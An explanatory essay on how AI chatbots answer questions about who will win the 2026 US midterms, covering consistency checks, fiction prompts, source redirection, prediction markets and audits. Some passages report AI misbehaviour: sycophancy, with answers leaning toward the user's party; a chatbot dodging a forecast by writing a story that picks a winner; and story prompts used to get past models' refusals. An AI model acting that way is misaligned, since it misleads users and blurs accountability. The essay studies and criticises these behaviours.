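Anyone can check immediately whether a chatbot's probabilities are consistent with each other, whereas checking their calibration takes many results. Suppose a chatbot gives Democrats and Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the same two-party race. If it had to trade at those odds, someone could sell it two contracts for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the Democrats win and the other paying $1 if the Republicans win. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out only $1, whoever won.

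Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into ten tests. For an event and its opposite, they measured inconsistency as

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

where p is the probability given to the event and q the probability given to its not happening. If the two add up to 100%, V is zero. A model failed a check if V reached 0.01, which is about what 50% and 60% produce. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but V is then almost six times as large, because the same gap matters more near certainty.

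OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed this check on 58% of questions from prediction platforms and 52% of those based on news articles. It failed about as often when the researchers merely reworded a question (56% and 53%). o1-mini is an old model, and current ones may do much better.

Consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. A chatbot that answers 50% to everything passes several of the consistency checks. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to make them consistent, but this didn't reliably improve its forecasts. The most informative check tested whether the chance of two events equals the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. On the platform questions, failures on this check had a correlation of 0.92 with worse Brier scores across the models tested.

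A forecast's probabilities for the two chambers should also be consistent with each other. In August, FiftyPlusOne gave Democrats an 85% chance of winning the House and a 55% chance of winning the Senate, and Republicans won both in just under 12% of simulations (Morris, 2026, *Democrats strongly favored to take the House, Senate tilts Democratic*). Democrats therefore won at least one chamber in about 88% of simulations, so they should have won both in about 85 + 55 − 88 = 52%. Morris reported that they won both in just over 50%, so the probabilities are consistent.

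Seat odds offer another test. On the eve of the vote, Decision Desk HQ gave Democrats these chances in the eight closest states, according to Stevenson:

| State | Chance of a Democratic win |
|---|---|
| Michigan | 75% |
| Maine | 65% |
| Texas | 62% |
| Alaska | 61% |
| Ohio | 54% |
| Kansas | 51% |
| Iowa | 47% |
| South Carolina | 39% |

The expected number of wins is the sum of these chances, 4.54, whether or not the races are independent. If Democrats also gained North Carolina, where they led more comfortably, and no other seat changed hands, they would have 47 seats outside these eight states. Their expected total would then be about 51.5, compared with Decision Desk HQ's projection of 52.

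Democrats needed to win at least four of the eight races to reach 51 seats. If the races were independent, they would have had a 78% chance. If every race shared the same polling error, their chance would have been 61%, the same as their chance of winning Alaska, their fourth-best state. Decision Desk HQ's 65% for the chamber falls between the two, as it should. A chatbot that quoted these state odds and then gave Democrats a 90% chance of control would have made a mistake.

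Probabilities can be arithmetically consistent and still be implausible. In 2020, FiveThirtyEight's model implied that Trump would have a 30% chance of losing the election even if he won California. Gelman and colleagues thought this far too high, since a Republican who wins California has almost certainly won in a landslide.

The number should also stay the same when the user mentions a party. Language models tend to agree with users, which is called sycophancy, and the Princeton audit found that ChatGPT's answers leaned slightly toward the user's own side. The audit didn't test probabilities, but a developer could by asking "Will we Democrats win the Senate?" and "Will we Republicans win the Senate?" in fresh conversations and checking that the two probabilities add up to 100%. One pair isn't enough, because answers vary randomly. If they typically vary by 5 points, 20 conversations for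 each party would usually reveal a bias of about 4 or 5 points.

### An answer to the Senate question

Here is how a chatbot could have answered "Who will win the US Senate?" on the evening of November 2, 2026:

> Democrats will probably win control of the Senate. I'd put their chance at about 70%, so Republicans have roughly a 3 in 10 chance of keeping it. As of today, November 2, the three forecasts I found, from Silver Bulletin, VoteHub and Decision Desk HQ, range from 65% to 82%. Two of them project 52 or 53 Democratic seats, and the party needs 51. The three forecasts rely on many of the same polls. If those polls overstate Democrats by 3 or 4 points across the country, Republicans will probably keep their majority.

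The first sentence answers the question, and the second defines "probably". The three forecasts average 71.5%, which rounds to 70%. Giving the Republicans' chance as well makes it harder for readers to treat the more likely result as certain.

The third sentence shows that forecasters disagree. A user could mistake the range for a limit on how wrong the forecasters might be, so the chatbot adds that the forecasts rely on many of the same polls. The seat projections show that a 70% chance can go with a narrow majority. The user can look for newer figures using the date and the names.

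The last sentence is based on the polling leads. Democrats needed a net gain of four seats, so if they held Michigan and won North Carolina, they needed three more. Silver Bulletin had them ahead by 4 points in Maine, 3.5 in Texas, 3.3 in Kansas and 3 in Ohio. If the polls overstated their leads by the same amount everywhere, an error of more than 3.3 points would have cost them Kansas and the majority. Orton (2026) got a similar answer from October averages in *Democratic Victory or Polling Miss*. Democrats kept a 51–49 majority if the polls overstated their leads by 2 points and lost it if the error was 4 points. Real errors differ from state to state, so "3 or 4 points" is precise enough.

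### No polls, a distant election, or a question about fairness

Most House districts never have a public poll. For these, FiftyPlusOne estimates what a poll would show from the district's past votes, the national mood and any incumbent's record, and adds an error of about 9 points on the margin. If we treat that as a standard deviation and combine it with an ordinary error of 5 points, the total is √(5² + 9²), or about 10.3 points. A candidate with an expected 4-point lead then has a 65% chance of winning, compared with 79% if the error were only 5 points.

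If a chatbot finds no polls of a race, it should say so first: "I found no polls of this race. The district usually votes Republican, so the Republican is favored, at odds of perhaps 2 to 1, but that's my own rough estimate." For a school board race with no party labels and no useful voting history, even a rough estimate would be a guess, and the chatbot should say that it has no basis for odds.

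For an election two years away, the odds should usually be closer to even. Gelman and colleagues explain that a good forecast already accounts for the changes a forecaster can expect, so nobody should be able to predict which way it will move next. If large swings in opinion are likely before the vote, the forecast has to allow for them. A chatbot asked in November 2026 who will win the 2028 presidential election could say, "It's close to even between the parties, and neither has chosen a candidate. You could ask again after the primaries." It should give odds for parties, since any named candidate might not run.

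A win probability doesn't answer a user who asks whether the election will be fair. Polls measure how people intend to vote, and Gelman and colleagues point out that poll-based models leave out ballots that arrive late, officials' decisions to reject votes, and people who give up because of long lines. A model's 70% chance of a Democratic win therefore doesn't indicate whether officials will count the votes properly. Market odds could reflect such worries, because traders bet on the official result, but a gap between markets and models isn't evidence of fraud. In 2020, Biden's chance of winning was 50% to 60% in markets and 70% to 90% in models, and one possible reason was that traders were overreacting to Trump's surprise win in 2016.

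People also disagree about what "fair" means, so a single probability that an election will be fair could not be checked against the result. The chatbot could instead break the question into parts that have answers, such as how many mail ballots the state rejected last time, who checks the count, which lawsuits are pending and when officials must certify the result. It could also give odds on some narrower questions, such as whether the state will certify on time, if it has a past record to base them on.

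## Predictions presented as fiction

A chatbot that won't give odds on the Senate may still write a story in which one party wins it. Whether the story amounts to a forecast depends mostly on who chose the winner and what the user wants to learn.

### A novel, a plan and a forecast in story form

Suppose that in October 2026 a novelist asks for a chapter set on the morning after the midterms, with Republicans still in control of the Senate. The novelist chose the outcome, so it is not evidence of what the model would forecast. Chatbots can follow such instructions closely. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes a 679-word story in which GPT-3.5 included almost everything the user had specified, from the characters and main events to the purchase of a scarf. Labeling the novelist's chapter as fiction is accurate and helps other readers avoid mistaking invented events for real ones. The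 label is more important for satire, because satire attributes invented words to real politicians.

A planning scenario starts from an assumption. For example, the director of a housing charity might ask what would happen to federal housing money if Democrats won the Senate. The director assumes the outcome but wants realistic consequences. The model should label only the Democratic win as fiction. Labeling the whole answer that way would be misleading, because what it says about committee chairs and presidential vetoes should be true.

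Other users ask for an election-night story and let the model pick the winner because they want to know who will win. They are asking for a forecast, and labeling the story as fiction disclaims the predicted winner, which is the only part they care about.

Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023), in *Memory of Fictional Information*, define fictional information as "decoupled" from the real world, meaning that nobody intends it to be judged against reality. The novelist's chapter fits that definition, as does the assumption in the charity's scenario, but the rest of the scenario does not. A user who wants a forecast intends to compare the story's winner with the real one, so the answer does not fit the definition even if it is called fiction.

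### Stories that predicted the Oscars

For a while, some evidence suggested that language models forecast better when asked for a story than when asked directly. In the spring of 2023, Pham and Cunningham tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the 2022 Academy Awards and on US inflation and unemployment (*Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, 2024). The models' training data ended in September 2021, before any of the results. The researchers either asked for a prediction directly or asked for a scene, set in the future, in which a character announced the outcome. They ran each prompt 100 times.

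| Award | GPT-4 correct when asked directly | GPT-4 correct in a story |
|---|---|---|
| Best Supporting Actor | 25% | 100% |
| Best Supporting Actress | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actor | 19% | 97% |
| Best Actress | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture | 2% | 18% |

Much of the gain came from getting GPT-4 to answer at all. When the researchers asked directly about Best Actor, it named a single nominee in only 26 of 100 trials and otherwise declined or listed several names. Of those 26 picks, 19 (73%) were right. But refusals don't explain the whole gain, because for Best Actress, about 22% of GPT-4's direct picks were right, compared with at least 42% of its picks in stories.

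The older GPT-3.5 did much worse in some categories. It named J. K. Simmons Best Supporting Actor in 83% of its stories, but Troy Kotsur won. So a user who keeps getting the same winner across several stories hasn't learned how likely that result is.

Both models refused to forecast inflation and unemployment directly, and the forecasts in their stories varied in accuracy. When the character giving the figures was an unnamed economist, they were mostly inaccurate. When it was Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell, GPT-4's range of unemployment estimates included the true figure every month, but its inflation estimates were less successful. When the researchers added the news that Russia had invaded Ukraine, the unemployment estimates got worse, if anything.

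Pham and Cunningham didn't test elections. But if changing the speaker can change an inflation estimate, an election story might have a different winner depending on whether it's set at Democratic or Republican headquarters.

### Newer models did worse with stories

A larger comparison of the two forms found the opposite. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested 12 newer models on 464 Metaculus questions, giving them the same news summaries either way. On the main set of 334 questions, 11 of the 12 models had worse Brier scores in story form. OpenAI's o3 went from 0.135 to 0.199, and DeepSeek-v3 went from 0.180 to 0.269, which is worse than answering 50% every time. The one exception, Qwen3-235B, improved only from 0.192 to 0.187. On the other 130 questions, 10 of the 12 models did worse in story form.

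Lu's stories were conversations between two famous forecasters. Lu had to tell the models that the pair never got anything wrong, because otherwise the models sometimes wrote scenes in which the forecasters sighed over a failed prediction. Such a scene is no use as a forecast, though it may make a better story. Two Claude models also gave chances of about 50% in their stories to events that happened about 80% of the time.

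The results probably differ partly because Lu's models generally answered direct questions, so the story form had few refusals to get around. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) also found that rewording a request had little or no effect on accuracy, and that some wordings reduced it. The Oscars result now looks specific to models from 2023. But Lu's models are also old, and neither comparison reported separate results for elections.

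### What the winner in a story can mean

When a model presents an election prediction as fiction, a reader can't tell whether it picked the more likely winner or the one that made a better story. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggested, as a weakly held belief, that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. If so, the winners it made up could have been close to arbitrary.

Even a story based on a good estimate leaves out the probability. Suppose a model correctly estimates the Democrats' chance of winning at 70%. If it reports that figure, its expected Brier score is 0.21. If it always writes a Democratic victory and readers take that as certain, the expected score is 0.30, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. If it varies the endings so that Democrats win in 70% of its stories, the expected score is 0.42, and three in ten users read about a Republican victory.

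Adding details to a story makes it less likely to come true. If Democrats have a 70% chance of winning a majority, and there is a 25% chance that such a majority would depend on Texas, the chance of a Democratic victory decided there is 0.7 × 0.25, or 17.5%. Yet a scene with cheering crowds in Austin may seem more believable than a bare statement that Democrats will win.

### How labels fail

A prediction labeled as fiction only in its first line can easily lose that label, for example when someone pastes the second paragraph into a group chat. An invented results report is especially risky because it looks so much like news, with a time, vote totals and a declared winner. Someone who sees it on election night has little reason to doubt it. Company bans on deceptive election content cover fake reports passed off as real, but they do little when an honest story loses its label by accident.

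A fiction label may not help much even when people see it. Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017), in *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, told 1,742 people either that a short story was based on true events or that it was based on fictional ones, and found no difference in how they read it. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, found that neither warning students about errors in stories nor making the stories easier to read reduced how much they later relied on the errors. Having readers look for errors after every sentence did help, although Dreyer (2013) notes that they still repeated 5% of the errors they had acknowledged. Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, report that readers pick up errors from fiction even when these contradict well-known facts.

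One explanation is that people who open a book labeled "Fairy Tales" know what to expect, but, as Gander and colleagues point out, that cue is usually missing when they later remember something from the book. They cite a study in which people who knew they were reading fiction came to believe that the Atlantic is the largest ocean.

These findings are more worrying for a story's background details than for its plot. Readers expect a writer to invent the winner of a fictional election, and anyone who believes the invented result will soon learn the real one. But readers may assume that the story's deadline for returning a mail ballot is accurate, so a chatbot should get real voting rules right even in a story.

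Fabricated evidence can influence people who know it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people deepfakes, which are AI-made videos of people saying things they never said. In the first two experiments, a local official seemed to admit taking a bribe. Among viewers who had been warned and believed the video was fake, 54% and 45% still used it to conclude that he was guilty. Only 12% and 10% of viewers concluded this after watching a control video with the confession obscured. In a third experiment, a vegan influencer seemed to admit eating meat, and 50% of the warned viewers who believed the video was fake still used it to conclude that the influencer had done so.

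Warnings did help in the second experiment, where 86% of people who saw the deepfake without a warning judged the official guilty because of it, compared with 47% of those specifically told that it was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some participants may have treated the video as a clue within a made-up story, because the official was fictional. Video may also persuade people differently from text.

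### "AI-generated" doesn't mean "fiction"

Labeling a story "AI-generated" isn't enough, because the label doesn't show whether the events happened. A reader who knows that a chatbot wrote a results report may still assume that the chatbot got the numbers from election officials.

In experiments, such labels have had small or inconsistent effects. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports an experiment in which 3,861 British adults saw an article on universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. An AI label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale but had no significant effect on support for the policy. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested AI-written messages on 1,601 Americans. The messages moved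 people's views of a policy by 9.74 points on average, and a label made no significant difference, although nearly everyone believed the label. The results don't rule out a label effect of up to about 2 points.

Labels can backfire. In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that disclosing AI authorship of science posts made correct information seem less credible and false information seem more credible. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also warns that if only some AI content is labeled, people may assume that anything unlabeled is authentic. None of these experiments tested a fiction label on an election story, and a fiction label is a much clearer warning than "AI-generated".

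### Cartoons for images, and an equivalent for text

When someone requests a picture that shows election interference or may discourage voting, OpenAI's tools produce a cartoon-like illustration instead of a realistic photo, according to the company's October 20 update. The style serves as a warning within the image itself, meant to make people less likely to mistake an imagined scene for evidence while leaving room for social commentary. OpenAI still bans using images, including cartoons, to interfere with elections.

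A cartoon of a burning ballot box still looks like a cartoon after someone crops or screenshots it. OpenAI also adds invisible watermarks and other data showing where an image came from, but Bernard notes that a determined person can remove them. Even when they survive, they identify the image as AI-made but don't show an ordinary viewer that the scene is imaginary.

OpenAI's update described no equivalent for text, where the need may be greater. The Social Science Research Council's *The Persuasive Risks of Generative AI Misinformation and the Evidence on Countermeasures* summarizes a meta-analysis of 24 publications with 33,801 participants. In more recent studies, people rated AI-generated text as more accurate and credible, but had grown more skeptical of fake images and video.

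Writers can make the text itself show that the events are imagined. In a planning scenario, "Democrats would take over the committees" is safer than "Democrats have taken over the committees", because the sentence still reads as hypothetical when someone copies it. A novelist can use invented candidates, an invented state or the format of a screenplay. A chatbot can also leave out a real news agency's name and exact vote totals, which make an invented report look authentic and rarely add much to a story.

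These techniques can make a response less useful, because satire often depends on real names and a charity planning for a new Congress needs to know about real committees. A chatbot could reasonably write a satirical speech in a real senator's voice but decline to present it as a breaking news alert. It also should not refuse every story about a future election, since most novelists are not trying to deceive voters.

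### When a scenario is more useful than a probability

A probability measures how likely a Democratic Senate is, but doesn't describe what would follow from it. The housing charity's director needs a scenario for that, preferably one for each party. Writing both also keeps either one from looking like a prediction.

Good planning often requires both scenarios and probabilities. Suppose that preparing for a Republican Senate would cost the charity $10,000 and save it $50,000 if Republicans kept control. Preparing is worthwhile if their chance is above 20%. The scenario helps the director estimate the savings, and a forecast of 30% shows that the expected benefit, $15,000, exceeds the cost. A chatbot that offered only the scenario would leave out the probability the director needs to make this comparison.

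A chatbot evades the question when a user asks who will win and it responds with a story about an invented election night. The user gets a winner without any odds, date or sources, and the developer can disown the answer if it is wrong. The chatbot should give the odds unless the developer has a good reason to refuse a forecast, in which case a story with a winner chosen by the model undermines that reason.

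When it is unclear whether a user wants a story or a forecast, the chatbot can ask who should win the election in the story. A novelist will usually have a preference. A user who replies "whoever is really going to win" wants a forecast, and the chatbot should treat the request as a forecasting question before it writes any fiction.

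## Sending the user to other sources

A chatbot that won't forecast an election can still point the user to someone who does. But the links and data feeds that AI companies arranged for 2026 covered how to vote and who had won. For a forecast, users had to rely on whatever pages the model found and cited.

### How redirection works

Before sending a user to another source, the software has to recognize that the question calls for one. Anthropic shows a banner on Claude.ai when users ask about voter registration, polling places, election dates or ballots, but it doesn't explain how it detects these questions. A filter that looks for the word "election" would also catch "Who will win the election?" and offer registration help to someone who wants odds. A model that classifies questions by meaning can distinguish requests for forecasts from requests for voting information, though it may misclassify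 questions with unusual wording.

The source that users are sent to can be chosen in advance or separately for each answer. Anthropic chose in advance by linking its US banner to TurboVote, a voter service from the nonprofit Democracy Works. A model that searches the web selects sources for each answer. A fixed link is easy to test and is the same for everyone, but it helps only with the questions its designers had in mind.

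A model that sends users to other sources may also answer the question itself. Claude shows its banner with an ordinary answer, and ChatGPT's replies include data from OpenAI's partners. Google's AI search feature, however, sometimes gave little more than links. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested Google and ChatGPT with voters' questions in January and February 2026. At first, Google wrote summaries that averaged about 225 words. From around February 2, many of its answers were a nine-word introduction and a list of links, although summaries returned on some days. Spot checks suggested that questions on other subjects still got summaries.

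Google's summaries had mentioned the state's official election site 55.6% of the time, and its link lists scored zero. That drop probably exaggerates the loss, because a bare list has no text that could recommend a site. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, and state and local government pages made up 41.5% of all links in the study, so many lists probably included an official site, though without guidance on which link to open first.

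When States United asked Google's AI why the format had changed, its answer mentioned accuracy, publishers' concerns and making AI search easier to monetize. But a model's explanation of its developer's decisions is poor evidence of the real reasons for them.

ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 88.2% of its answers about where to vote, but in 33.6% of its answers to other questions. A chatbot can't identify a polling place without the voter's address and a precinct map, so it has to send the user to an official lookup tool. It doesn't have to redirect a forecast question, because it can always produce a name or a percentage, even if it has little to base one on.

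### What the 2026 arrangements covered

Democracy Works (2026) supplies OpenAI with voting locations, ballot information, registration help and ID rules. Its data covers elections from Congress to school boards, in places with more than 5,000 people. OpenAI also shows live vote counts from the Associated Press for US and Brazilian elections, but only after polls close. By late October, Anthropic had also announced a partnership with Democracy Works to include state voting information in Claude's conversations.

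Neither TurboVote nor the Associated Press can help a user who asks on the evening of November 2 who will win the Senate. TurboVote can help the user find a polling place, and the Associated Press has no votes to report until counts begin to arrive the next day. Even then, a partial count isn't a forecast, because the places that report first may favor one party.

The companies had a good reason to start with questions about voting procedures. The office that publishes a registration deadline also enforces it, so it is the obvious place to send people. No office is responsible for election forecasts, and linking to one forecaster can look like an endorsement.

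Amazon told *The Washington Post* that its Alexa assistant draws on sources such as the Associated Press, Ballotpedia and Real Clear Politics for election answers. Real Clear Politics publishes polling averages, which give some indication of who will win.

### Where a forecast question could go

Four kinds of page address the question, and they leave different amounts of work to the user.

| Destination | What the user finds | Main drawbacks |
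|---|---|---|
| Polling average | Each candidate's current support | No chance of winning, and nothing for races without polls |
| Poll-based model | A chance of winning and a range of likely results | Relies on assumptions that are hard for a reader to check |
| Expert ratings | A label for each race, such as "toss-up" or "leans Republican" | Usually no number, and no odds for control of the chamber |
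| Prediction market | A price that changes as people trade | Unreliable when few people trade, and the host earns money from betting |

For control of the Senate, a poll-based model or a market gives the most direct answer. A user sent to polling averages has to combine several state races, and most people will treat the polls' errors as independent when they do. Race ratings have the same problem, but they are useful for House districts that nobody has polled.

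Silver Bulletin published its daily national forecasts to subscribers in 2024, so a link to a good model may lead to a page the user has to pay for. A free polling average may then be more helpful, provided the chatbot explains that a lead in the polls isn't the same as a chance of winning.

### Prediction markets as a source

Prediction markets are a convenient source for a chatbot to cite because they reduce a race to one current number. The strongest recent case for trusting that number is *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026), which studied trading on Kalshi between October 4 and Election Day 2024, using data that Kalshi supplied.

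Kalshi's election prices didn't follow its traders' politics, which weakens the criticism that bettors are too unlike voters for their prices to be trustworthy. The traders did differ from voters, as about 86% were men and half were under 30. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, while the market favored Donald Trump. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to how their home areas voted.

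Over the last month of the presidential race, Kalshi had an average Brier score of 0.185 and Polymarket 0.166, while the three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252 (lower is better). Crane and Strumpf also calculated that a trader who believed one of the models and bet against Kalshi's price every day would have lost between 92 and 100 cents of every dollar staked on the national race.

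These results are less decisive than they sound. The models gave Trump a 50% to 51% chance on average and Kalshi gave him about 57%, so his win was only about 1.1 times as likely under Kalshi's forecast. The imaginary trader kept buying Harris contracts, which all became worthless on the same night, so thirty days of losses reflect one outcome. In all seven battleground states, Kalshi also beat both models that published state forecasts, but Trump won all seven, so any source slightly more confident in him would have done the same. In 19 Senate races, where the results were more varied, Kalshi scored 0.090 and FiveThirtyEight 0.094, nearly a tie.

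The study gives chatbots the clearest reason for caution when they quote small markets. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House districts six days before the vote, and they attracted $236,000 in total, an average of less than $10,000 each. Kalshi scored 0.241 on these races, barely better than answering 50% every time, while FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192. Six days is a short test, but a price backed by only a few thousand dollars is easy to move, so a chatbot that quotes one should say how much money is behind it.

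Large markets can depend on one person too. In fall 2024, a single trader with several accounts built a position on Trump at Polymarket that reportedly exceeded $30 million, more than 100 times the total traded in Kalshi's markets on 24 House districts. Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 59.5% over the final month, 2.4 points above Kalshi's, and Crane and Strumpf don't try to estimate how much of the gap came from this trader. The economist Rajiv Sethi told *The Wall Street Journal* that manipulation was a likely explanation for Polymarket's prices, but withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, after the trader's identity and motive became known. Someone may place a huge bet because they believe it will win, and this one did win. But a user who saw 59.5% couldn't have known how much it reflected one person's opinion.

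Commercial ties are another reason for caution. In June 2025 the social network X, which belonged to Grok's developer xAI, named Polymarket its official prediction market partner. In November 2025 Google announced that Google Finance would include odds from Kalshi and Polymarket. The forecaster Nate Silver was a paid adviser to Polymarket in 2024, although he publicly criticized its prices.

These deals give a company a possible motive to favor a partner when someone asks its chatbot about an election, though they don't show that any chatbot does so. A link to a betting exchange also takes users to a site where they can lose money. A chatbot should disclose the relationship when it links to a partner's odds.

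There is some evidence of a chatbot citing its owner's products. ISD found that, of six models, only Meta's Muse Spark tended to cite social media, particularly Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. Grok, by contrast, never cited X. Muse Spark's answers were about equally likely to be inaccurate whether or not they cited social media.

### What audits of voting information imply for forecasts

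A chatbot that sends users to good sources also needs to summarize them accurately, because most people will read the summary and not open the link. Audits have tested how well chatbots pass on facts about elections, though mostly about voting.

In an early test in January 2024, AI Democracy Projects (2024) brought together election officials and AI experts to question five models. Teams of testers voted on each answer and judged about half of the answers inaccurate and, according to Fortune (2024), 40% harmful. The sample was small, and Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* notes that the testers reached the models through APIs, not the chatbots that voters use. Those models are now obsolete, so the figures are useful mainly as history.

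Results from later audits differ on how much has changed, partly because the auditors counted different things. States United found factual errors in 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in fall 2025, and none in either a few months later. But it counted omissions separately, and 88.9% of ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor left someone out. ISD included answers with missing steps in the 29% it rated faulty, and it deliberately chose states with recent rule changes or disputes. It rated 71% of answers in English accurate and complete, but only 55% in Spanish. A forecast could lose its date or caveats in the same way, though ISD didn't test that.

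#### Finding the right race

The largest test of basic facts came from *The Washington Post*. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six chatbots for guides to the ballot at addresses in every US county and collected more than 3,000. The chatbots didn't identify the congressional district 48% of the time, and when they named one, it was wrong 22% of the time. So about 41% of all the guides had the right district and 11% had the wrong one.

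To answer a question such as "Who will win my House race?", a chatbot has to identify the user's district correctly. For one Maryland address in the 4th District, Google's AI Mode gave the 5th District and listed Representative Steny Hoyer as running for reelection, although he had announced his retirement in January. A chatbot that made this mistake could find reliable odds for a race in which the user can't vote. Asking who will win the Senate avoids this problem because the answer doesn't depend on the user's address.

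Schaul and Duncan traced some errors to websites that appeared to be largely AI-generated. ChatGPT put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district, citing a site whose owner called it "a small beta site" and was surprised that ChatGPT had used it. If a chatbot will rely on such a site for an easily checked fact like a district boundary, it might also rely on an amateur forecast, which is harder to check.

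The companies' partnerships with Democracy Works didn't prevent these errors. ChatGPT and Claude added links to a trusted partner below many of their answers, and chatbots usually included a warning or an official lookup tool. But this advice often came after hundreds of words of confident, partly wrong information. A forecast that told users to check Silver Bulletin only after giving them an outdated number would have the same problem.

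#### Links that don't work and sources that don't help

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested chatbots by posing as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories. Hendrix (2026) interviewed Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. Every chatbot disputed every conspiracy theory, even under repeated questioning. But about a third of all answers had a factual error, about a third had broken links or misleading citations, and half had at least one of these problems.

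Norden said many of the broken links led to Justice Department and federal cybersecurity agency pages, often because the Trump administration had taken them down. He also wondered what chatbots would do if agencies that people once trusted began to publish bad information. So a link to an official site isn't always reliable, even for procedural questions. With forecasts, a more common problem is likely to be that the link works but the forecaster has updated the number, so it no longer matches the one in the answer.

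The chatbots' firmness about conspiracy theories is encouraging, but it may not carry over to forecasts. A model can cite years of investigations to rebut a false claim about voting machines. But no evidence can settle before the vote whether the polls are wrong, so a model may be more likely to give in when a hopeful supporter insists that they are.

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports the most alarming figure, that 90% of four chatbots' answers to questions about the midterms were flawed. The company ran 3,136 prompts on all kinds of news and used AI judges to grade the answers. The judges agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. An answer counted as flawed if it had a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. Bloomberg Government put the share with factual errors at nearly 36%, so most of the flawed answers had no factual error.

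That makes the 90% figure hard to apply to forecasts, since a judge looking for partisan lean could mark down an accurate forecast that heavily favors one side. Forum AI also treats commercial sources as a risk to quality, and found at least one in more than 45% of all answers. A betting exchange or a subscription newsletter would probably count as commercial, so a chatbot might be marked down for citing the pages that best answer the question.

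Across all subjects, Claude had the highest average score for source quality, yet 41% of its answers contained a false claim, compared with about 9% of ChatGPT's. ISD likewise found no clear link between the models' citation habits and their accuracy. A chatbot that cites a respectable source may therefore still copy the forecaster's number incorrectly.

None of these audits checked that directly. A researcher could do so with little effort by asking several chatbots each day for a named forecaster's current Senate odds and comparing the answers with the forecaster's page.

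### When the chatbot remembers the user

Chatbots increasingly store notes about their users, and these notes can affect which sources the chatbots cite. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested this on six models from OpenAI and Anthropic with five questions, including which party would win the Senate majority.

For each question, every model received the same ten search results: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one article with a false or unsupported claim. On the Senate question, that article alleged without evidence that fake mail ballots had changed Senate results in Nevada. The conditions differed only in a short note about the user, such as "The user identifies as a Republican." One condition had no note, and in another the note said that the user kept a houseplant. Six models, five questions, ten conditions and ten repetitions gave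 3,000 trials.

Naming a favorite publisher had the largest effect. A note that the user liked to read a particular outlet made that outlet 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. For two of the OpenAI models, the note raised how often a right-leaning publisher appeared there from 24% of answers to 78%. The Claude models already cited about seven of the ten articles, so a preferred source mostly moved up the list. The OpenAI models cited only about three, so the note often determined whether a source was cited at all.

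Some users would welcome this, since they had said they liked the publisher. The effect of party is harder to defend. Hagar scored the first three articles in each answer by subtracting the number of left-leaning ones from the number of right-leaning ones and dividing by the number cited. Without a note, all six models leaned left, with scores from −0.10 to −0.36. Telling them that the user was a Republican moved the average 0.125 to the right. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the score by two-thirds, so the effect equaled about one such swap in every five answers. The shift for Democrats was smaller and could have been due to chance. Mentioning the houseplant had no detectable effect on average.

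Another note described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the midterms. It also moved citations to the political right, and it raised the share of answers citing a false or unsupported article by 6.3 percentage points. Most of that increase came from Claude Opus 5.5, which cited such articles in 54% of its answers, up from 24%. The OpenAI models never cited them. Hagar also counted answers that criticized the articles' claims, so a citation doesn't mean that the model endorsed them.

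The experiment measured citations, so it can't show whether a Republican and a Democrat would be given different odds. Hagar averaged the results over all five questions, although the effects of publisher and party remained when any one question was left out. Hagar also ran the tests on purpose-built software rather than in ChatGPT or Claude, whose stored notes are longer and messier. Still, a user of a commercial chatbot may not know what it has stored, and so may not know why it recommended one forecaster over another.

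### Choosing a source is a judgment

Even if it remembers nothing about the user, a model that refers people to other sources has to choose which ones. On the eve of the midterms, Silver Bulletin's and Decision Desk HQ's estimates of the chance of a Democratic Senate were more than 16 percentage points apart. A chatbot could have linked to either without a fact-checker objecting, and it could have truthfully said that it hadn't made a prediction.

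Other people will try to influence which sources a model chooses. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that campaign strategists had begun to publish material in formats that chatbots seem more likely to draw on, such as bullet points. A group that wanted its candidate to look like a winner could easily publish a "forecast" in the same style, and a model that picks whichever page is easiest to summarize would be likely to send users to it.

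A developer can reduce these problems by choosing forecast sources in advance, as Anthropic did with TurboVote for voting information. It could publish the list and the reasons for it, include forecasters who use different methods, and show everyone the same list regardless of what the chatbot has stored about them. Someone would have to keep the list up to date. FiveThirtyEight would have been on almost any such list in 2024, but ABC News closed it in March 2025. For many local races no forecaster would qualify, and the chatbot should then say that it found no forecast instead of linking to one for a different election.
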